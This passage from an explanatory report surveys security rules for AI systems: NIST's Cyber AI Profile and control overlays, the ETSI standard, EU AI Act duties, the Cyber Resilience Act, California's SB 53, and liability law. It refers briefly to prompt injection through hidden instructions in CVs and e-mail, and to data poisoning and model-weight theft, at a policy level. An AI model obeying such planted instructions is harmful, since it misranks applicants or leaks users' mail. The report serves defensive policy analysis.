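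The draft gives least privilege high priority for securing AI systems, because these systems can interact in unpredictable ways and may need their own rules on permissions. It gives change management moderate priority, warning that even a small change to a model may create risks that nobody can predict without making the change and testing the result. It also treats a model as being as sensitive as its training data and any data it can reach. A hospital that followed this advice would protect a model trained on patients' records as carefully as the records themselves.

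The rating for vulnerability disclosure is harder to defend. The draft puts disclosure in the foundational category for AI systems and says that standard practices apply, even though model faults are hard to reproduce and one weakness may affect several developers. The draft gives disclosure high priority only for resisting attacks that use AI, because such attacks may exploit flaws faster.

The Profile is voluntary, and no one inspects those who say they follow it. It is still a preliminary draft, which Megas and colleagues published on 16 December 2025 and took comments on until 30 January 2026. In May, Victoria Pillitteri, who manages NIST's security engineering and risk management group, said she expected a profile "sometime this summer", according to Washington Technology's *NIST aims for summer release of AI cyber guidelines* (2026). The next publication was *Workshop Summary Report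 for "Cyber AI Profile" Hybrid Workshop* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2026), which lists the Profile's stability over time and the need for consistent terms among the main themes of the January workshop on the draft. In mid-November, NIST was still reviewing comments on the 2025 draft.

### How an overlay adapts a control

The Profile describes outcomes and lets organisations choose how to achieve them. NIST's more detailed guidance is in SP 800-53, a catalogue of security controls that US federal agencies must use for their own systems and that many companies use voluntarily. An overlay adapts controls from the catalogue to a particular kind of system. In January 2026, NIST (2026) released an annotated outline of an overlay for predictive AI, the first in a planned series called COSAiS.

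Least privilege, control AC-06, is an example of this adaptation. The control already belongs to NIST's moderate baseline, the set of controls for systems whose failure could do serious harm. The outline applies it to the whole life of the AI system and to the permissions of services, models and AI agents as well as people. Under this guidance, organisations should consider giving the training process, the running model and the monitoring software separate identities, each with access only to the data, model files and computers it needs. The entry also cites the poisoning attacks in NIST's taxonomy that the control addresses.

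One of the outline's two use cases is software that screens CVs and learns from later interviews and hires. Under the adapted control, the training program could read past applications and store a new model for testing, but not replace the model in service. The scoring program could read a new CV and record a score, but it could not change the training data. An attacker who took over the scoring program could falsify scores but would not gain direct access to the next model's training data.

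NIST's outline so far adapts 11 controls, and for ten of them it changes only the discussion that accompanies the requirement. For the other, vulnerability scanning, it also specifies scans at deployment, after significant changes to the model or its data pipeline, and at intervals that the organisation chooses. Six of the 11 are outside the moderate baseline, so adopting them would probably mean new work for an organisation. Almost 50 other controls are candidates for the overlay, including output filtering, provenance records and differential privacy.

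Some of the advice would not transfer well to language models. The outline suggests checking input for system commands, much as software detects SQL injection. That could work for a classifier that expects sensor readings, but a malicious instruction in a CV may consist of ordinary words. NIST plans separate overlays for generative AI and agents, which will need different advice on this point.

Those overlays are late. NIST planned to publish the first draft early in the 2026 fiscal year, which began in October 2025. In its January outline, it moved the date to between April and June 2026, and in May Pillitteri expected the predictive overlay in the summer and the agent overlay by early autumn. On 20 October, NIST renamed the project *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, but the project's page still listed the January outline as the latest document. NIST aims to finish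 the series in 2027 if it has the resources. Even then, organisations may borrow "as many – or as few" of the suggestions as they find relevant.

### The UK code and the ETSI standard

The UK government published its voluntary AI Cyber Security Code of Practice in January 2025, intending it as a basis for an international standard. ETSI, a European standards organisation, issued a technical specification that April, *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI)* (2025). It then developed the specification into a European standard, EN 304 223, which ETSI (2026) announced on 14 January 2026. According to *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security*, by the trade association techUK, the standard also builds on earlier guidelines from the British and American cybersecurity agencies.

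UKAuthority's *ETSI publishes principles for cyber security of AI* reports that the 2025 specification contains 13 principles and 72 more detailed provisions. The principles cover five phases of a system's life. The last column below applies them to the e-mail assistant.

| Phase | Subjects of the principles | Example for the e-mail assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Staff awareness, secure design, threats and risks, human responsibility | Decide whether it may send mail without approval |
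| Development | Assets, infrastructure, suppliers, documentation, testing | Record which model and add-ons it uses, and test them together |
| Deployment | Communication with users and others it affects | Tell users what it can read and where it may fail |
| Maintenance | Updates and monitoring | Repeat security tests after a major change of model |
| End of life | Disposal of data and models | Delete the fine-tuned model as well as the stored mail |

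The last phase, retiring the assistant, is easy to overlook. A company may delete the mailbox copies but keep the fine-tuned model, from which an attacker might still extract private text.

The code also assigns provisions to particular roles, including developers, system operators and data custodians. This is useful when several companies share responsibility for one assistant. ETSI's *A world first* (2026) presents the standard as a set of minimum requirements for everyone in the AI supply chain. The standard exempts academics who build and test systems only for research, according to the catalogue entry for ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI)* (2026).

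Neither the code nor the standard creates a legal duty by itself. Buyers can make the standard binding by writing it into a contract, and a supplier that then ignores it risks a claim for breach. The contract should also specify the testing required, because a document of about 16 pages cannot set a test for every kind of system. Otherwise, a supplier that ran a hundred old attacks and one that hired adaptive attackers could both say that they had tested their product.

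### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act of 2024 applies to companies that supply AI systems in the EU, wherever the companies are based. Under Article 15, providers of "high-risk" systems must maintain an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout the system's life. The Act classifies systems as high-risk mainly by what they are for.

Article 15(5) requires these systems to be resilient against unauthorised outsiders who exploit vulnerabilities to alter their use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, providers must take measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control the following:

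- poisoning of the training data
- poisoning of pre-trained components
- inputs designed to make a model err, which the Act calls adversarial examples or model evasion
- confidentiality attacks
- flaws in the model

The list does not mention prompt injection, but a hidden instruction in a CV would probably count as an input designed to make the model err. The applicant might argue that the recruiter had invited the submission.

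The recruiter's tool is high-risk because the Act lists software that filters job applications. The bank's fraud classifier is not, because the entry on credit scoring makes an exception for detecting financial fraud. An ordinary e-mail assistant is not on the list either, although an attacker might use it to obtain years of correspondence. The high-risk category reflects the danger a system poses to people's health, safety and rights, which does not reliably indicate how much an attacker could gain from it.

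A provider of recruitment software assesses its own compliance and keeps technical documentation, which national authorities can demand. The authorities can fine it up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so the limit for a company with a turnover of €2 billion is €60 million. For small companies, the limit is the lower of the two amounts, which would be €150,000 for a start-up with a turnover of €5 million.

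These duties do not apply yet. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as medical devices (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*).

Late technical standards were a major reason for the delay. The European Commission asked two standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write standards for the Act, including one on cybersecurity. A company that follows a standard listed in the EU's Official Journal is presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirement unless an authority shows otherwise. EN 304 223 would create this presumption only if the EU listed it for that purpose. Until a listed standard exists, each provider has to work out for itself what resilience against poisoning means.

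Article 55 covers general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model does so if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The developer must conduct and document adversarial testing, report serious incidents, and ensure adequate protection for the model and its physical infrastructure. The duties began in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to fine developers a year later. A voluntary code of practice from 2025 offers one way to comply. Developers that sign it define a security goal by naming the attackers they intend to stop. These must include insiders, as well as outsiders who are not backed by a state. RAND's security levels are also defined by the attackers they are meant to stop.

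Article 55 may impose duties on the developer of the language model in an ordinary AI office assistant, but Article 15 does not cover the software company that connects the model to a mailbox, even though that connection causes most of the danger.

### Reporting under the Cyber Resilience Act

The Cyber Resilience Act, another EU law, may also cover that software company. It applies to hardware and software products that connect to a device or network, whether or not they contain AI. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report both actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents that affect a product's security. For an exploited vulnerability, they must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning about it, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of having a fix or mitigation. The reports go to a national response team and ENISA.

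The reporting duty would not have covered the Copilot flaw that Microsoft fixed in 2025, even if it had already begun. The duty applies when there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has exploited a vulnerability, and Microsoft said the flaw had affected no customers. A service that runs entirely on its vendor's servers may also fall outside the law. The reports will add to the evidence about real attacks but will leave out many flaws that researchers find before attackers do.

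Most of the Act's other duties begin on 11 December 2027, including the requirement that manufacturers, on the basis of a risk assessment, sell products without known exploitable vulnerabilities. This suits ordinary software, which a manufacturer can patch before it goes on sale. If applied literally to prompt injection, the requirement could keep almost every agent that reads strangers' text off the market. But the Act defines an exploitable vulnerability as one that an adversary could use effectively under practical operating conditions. A manufacturer could therefore argue that its assistant complies because it cannot send anything without the user's approval, even though the model can still be misled. The argument would be much weaker for an assistant that can send email without approval.

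### Frontier developers and US state law

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. Its main duties fall on developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The framework must describe how they protect unreleased model weights from unauthorised modification or transfer by insiders or outsiders.

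The law does not set a minimum level of protection or require an independent audit. Developers must describe how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks and the measures against them, but they do not have to have an auditor check the security of the weights. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have required annual audits, but the governor vetoed it in 2024.

SB 53 also requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. Stealing a model's weights counts as such an incident only if it results in death or injury, so a developer might not have to report a theft before it causes such harm. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2% of a covered developer's annual revenue. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, takes a similar approach but gives developers 72 hours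 to report. The federal government may challenge such laws, because an executive order of December 2025 created a task force to contest state AI regulation in court.

| Measure | Whom it binds | Main duty | Who checks | Cost of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber AI Profile and overlays | Nobody directly | Choose and prioritise controls | The organisation itself | None directly |
| UK code and EN 304 223 | Companies that promise to follow them | Meet baseline provisions in each phase | The company or its customers | Possible claim for breach of contract |
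| AI Act, Article 15 | Providers of high-risk systems, from December 2027 or August 2028 | Resist attacks, including poisoning and evasion | Often the provider first, then national authorities | Up to €15 million or 3% of turnover |
| AI Act, Article 55 | Developers of the largest general-purpose models | Test models, protect them and report serious incidents | European Commission | Up to €15 million or 3% of turnover |
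| Cyber Resilience Act | Manufacturers of connected products | Report exploited flaws now; meet security requirements from December 2027 | National authorities | Up to €15 million or 2.5% of turnover |
| California's SB 53 | The largest frontier developers | Publish a risk framework and follow it | State attorney general | Up to $1 million per violation |

### Requiring robustness that nobody can guarantee

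The AI Act requires security solutions that are "appropriate to the relevant circumstances and the risks", so compliance depends on the measures a provider takes, not on whether an attack occurs or succeeds. A law that demanded complete resistance would amount to a ban on large models, because nobody knows how to make one resist every attack.

Providers must also take account of the generally acknowledged state of the art, so the requirement rises as defences improve, without a change in the law. This does not ensure that the defences are good. The best model on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard still misclassifies more than a quarter of images under attack, and a provider who used an equally strong defence could say that nobody had a better one. The standard works better for whole systems, where the state of the art includes permission limits that do not depend on the model.

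Providers also have to produce evidence. Article 9 of the AI Act requires them to test high-risk systems against measures and "probabilistic thresholds" that they define in advance, and their technical documentation must include dated and signed test reports. Suppose the recruiter's supplier decides that hidden instructions may change the ranking of fewer than 1% of manipulated CVs. If none of n test CVs succeeds, the supplier can claim this with 95% confidence when

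0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05

which takes 299 tests. If one attack succeeds, the supplier needs 473. An inspector can check this arithmetic and the signed reports. Because a fixed set of attacks reveals little about applicants who adapt to the tool, the test plan also has to say what the attackers knew and how many times they could try.

The supplier also chose the 1% threshold. Article 9 requires the remaining risk to be acceptable but sets no limit on how many applicants may be wrongly ranked. Authorities can challenge the supplier's judgement, and a technical standard may eventually provide a common figure.

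Critics of flexible wording can point to the US case of LabMD, a medical testing company. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had ordered it to adopt a reasonable security programme, but in 2018 a federal appeals court threw out the order because it was too vague about what the company had to do. More exact rules, however, become outdated. A law requiring models to pass the standard injection tests of a few years ago would now have little effect, since OpenAI's latest models already get top scores on the commonly used ones.

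Legislators could write more precise rules for the software around a model. For example, a rule could forbid an assistant from emailing a new recipient without the user's approval. The company would understand the rule, an inspector could easily test it, and ordinary code could enforce it whatever the model did. But a rule written for email would not suit an agent that writes code.

### Who pays after an attack

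Regulators can act before anyone suffers a loss, while liability law mostly decides who pays afterwards. Musser and colleagues discussed how existing US law might already give companies a reason to secure their AI systems through negligence, product liability and the FTC's contested powers, though none of these offers a victim a straightforward claim.

To win a negligence case, the victim must show that a company owed them a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and so caused a loss for which the law gives compensation. US judges sometimes judge reasonable care by a formula from a 1947 case about a barge. A company is careless if it omits a precaution for which

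B < P × L

where B is the cost of the precaution, P the probability of harm without it, and L the size of the loss. In the earlier example, a company gained £500,000 a year by letting its assistant send e-mail without approval, while attacks were expected to cost the people it wrote to £1 million. If requiring approval would prevent those attacks, B is £500,000 and P × L is £1 million, so the company should require it. In a real case, lawyers would dispute both figures, because nobody has good data on how often such attacks occur.

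Ferraro, a lawyer at Crowell & Moring, suggests in *NIST Releases Draft Framework for AI Cybersecurity, Solicits Public Comment* that regulators and plaintiffs could come to use the Cyber AI Profile as a benchmark, although it is not binding. A victim might argue that a careful company would have restricted its agent's permissions because the Profile gives this high priority. The company could reply that the Profile is only a preliminary draft and describes its priorities as subjective.

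A victim who proves that the company was careless may still recover nothing. Courts in many US states do not allow negligence claims for purely financial losses, such as those from a leaked price list. The company may also argue that the attacker is to blame. That defence is weaker when the attack was foreseeable, as prompt injection now is, but the victim still has to prove what happened, and the company or its supplier may hold the logs needed to do so.

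Product liability can make a manufacturer pay for harm from a defective product even if it took care. In many US states, a victim who claims a design defect must show that a safer design was feasible. Nobody can build a language model that is immune to prompt injection, but the victim could point to a safer design for the whole product, such as one with narrower permissions or one that keeps untrusted text away from its tools. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues' designs would be useful evidence that such products are feasible.

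US courts have also disagreed about whether software is a product. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims against Character Technologies to proceed, treating its chatbot app as a product to the extent that the claims concerned defects in the app's design. The case followed a teenager's death and involved no attacker, so it helps victims of attacks only in arguing that software is a product.

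The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to software and AI systems put on the market after 9 December 2026. Courts must consider relevant safety requirements, including those on cybersecurity, when they decide whether a product is defective. A manufacturer cannot reduce its liability merely because someone else, such as a hacker, contributed to the harm. Courts can order a manufacturer to disclose evidence, and in some cases they can presume a defect if the technology makes one excessively difficult to prove.

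The directive compensates individuals for death, injury, damaged property, and destroyed or corrupted data that they do not use for professional purposes. It would help someone whose home an attacker damaged by taking over an agent that controls the heating, but not the company whose price list leaked. The Commission also proposed a separate directive on fault-based claims involving AI, but withdrew it in 2025 after governments and legislators failed to agree.

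The FTC can act against unfair or deceptive business practices in the United States. Deception is the simpler case because the FTC can challenge a misleading claim without deciding how secure an agent should be. For example, it can act if a company advertises an agent as immune to prompt injection when the company's own tests show otherwise. To show that poor security is unfair, the FTC must prove that the practice causes or is likely to cause substantial injury, that consumers cannot reasonably avoid the injury, and that other benefits do not outweigh it.

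In 2015 a federal appeals court confirmed, in a case against the hotel group Wyndham, that the FTC could treat poor data security as an unfair practice. The LabMD ruling then limited the orders the FTC can impose. In 2021 the Supreme Court ruled that the FTC could not obtain money for consumers through its main route to the courts. The FTC also generally cannot fine a company for a first unfair practice. A company may therefore face little more than legal fees and years under an order for a first failure, though breaking that order can lead to large penalties.

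### Extending cybersecurity law or writing rules for AI

Those who want to extend existing law argue that an AI system is mostly ordinary software and that attackers often target its ordinary parts. Companies already have staff who manage passwords, suppliers and incidents, and a separate set of AI rules could divide the work between teams that seldom talk to each other. Most participants in the CSET workshop favoured adapting existing procedures. NIST has taken the same approach, and Pillitteri told the May conference that the new guidance was "not a rip and replace", as Washington Technology reports.

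The case for separate rules is that an attack on a model may not involve the events that existing laws cover. If an applicant uses a hidden instruction to reach the top of the recruiter's list, a better candidate loses the job, but nobody has stolen personal data or broken into a computer, so laws on data breaches and unauthorised access may not apply. Article 15 of the AI Act addresses this case directly. ETSI also justifies its standard by arguing that AI presents a distinct challenge, with risks such as data poisoning that need their own defences.

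The e-mail assistant is not on the AI Act's list of high-risk uses, but if it leaks customers' details, the EU's general data protection law already applies. That law requires appropriate security for personal data, and the organisation responsible must normally report a breach within 72 hours. If legislators replaced general rules with AI-specific ones, they would have to predict every dangerous use of a model.

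Using both kinds of law avoids these gaps but creates duplicate work. If attackers use prompt injection to steal job applications through a recruitment product after December 2027, the manufacturer may have to send a warning within 24 hours under the Cyber Resilience Act, and the recruiter may have 72 hours to notify a data protection authority. The AI Act may require another report within 15 days if this counts as a serious incident. Each report requires different information, and the people completing them are also trying to stop the attack.

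To reduce duplication, the EU allows a high-risk AI product that meets the Cyber Resilience Act's requirements to count as meeting the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15 of the AI Act, provided that its declaration of conformity demonstrates the level of protection Article 15 requires. The manufacturer can then do one risk assessment for both laws, but it has to cover poisoning and evasion as well as conventional security issues such as passwords and patches. This does not cover Article 15's requirements on accuracy and robustness, so the supplier of a recruitment tool would still have to show that it ranks honest applicants properly.
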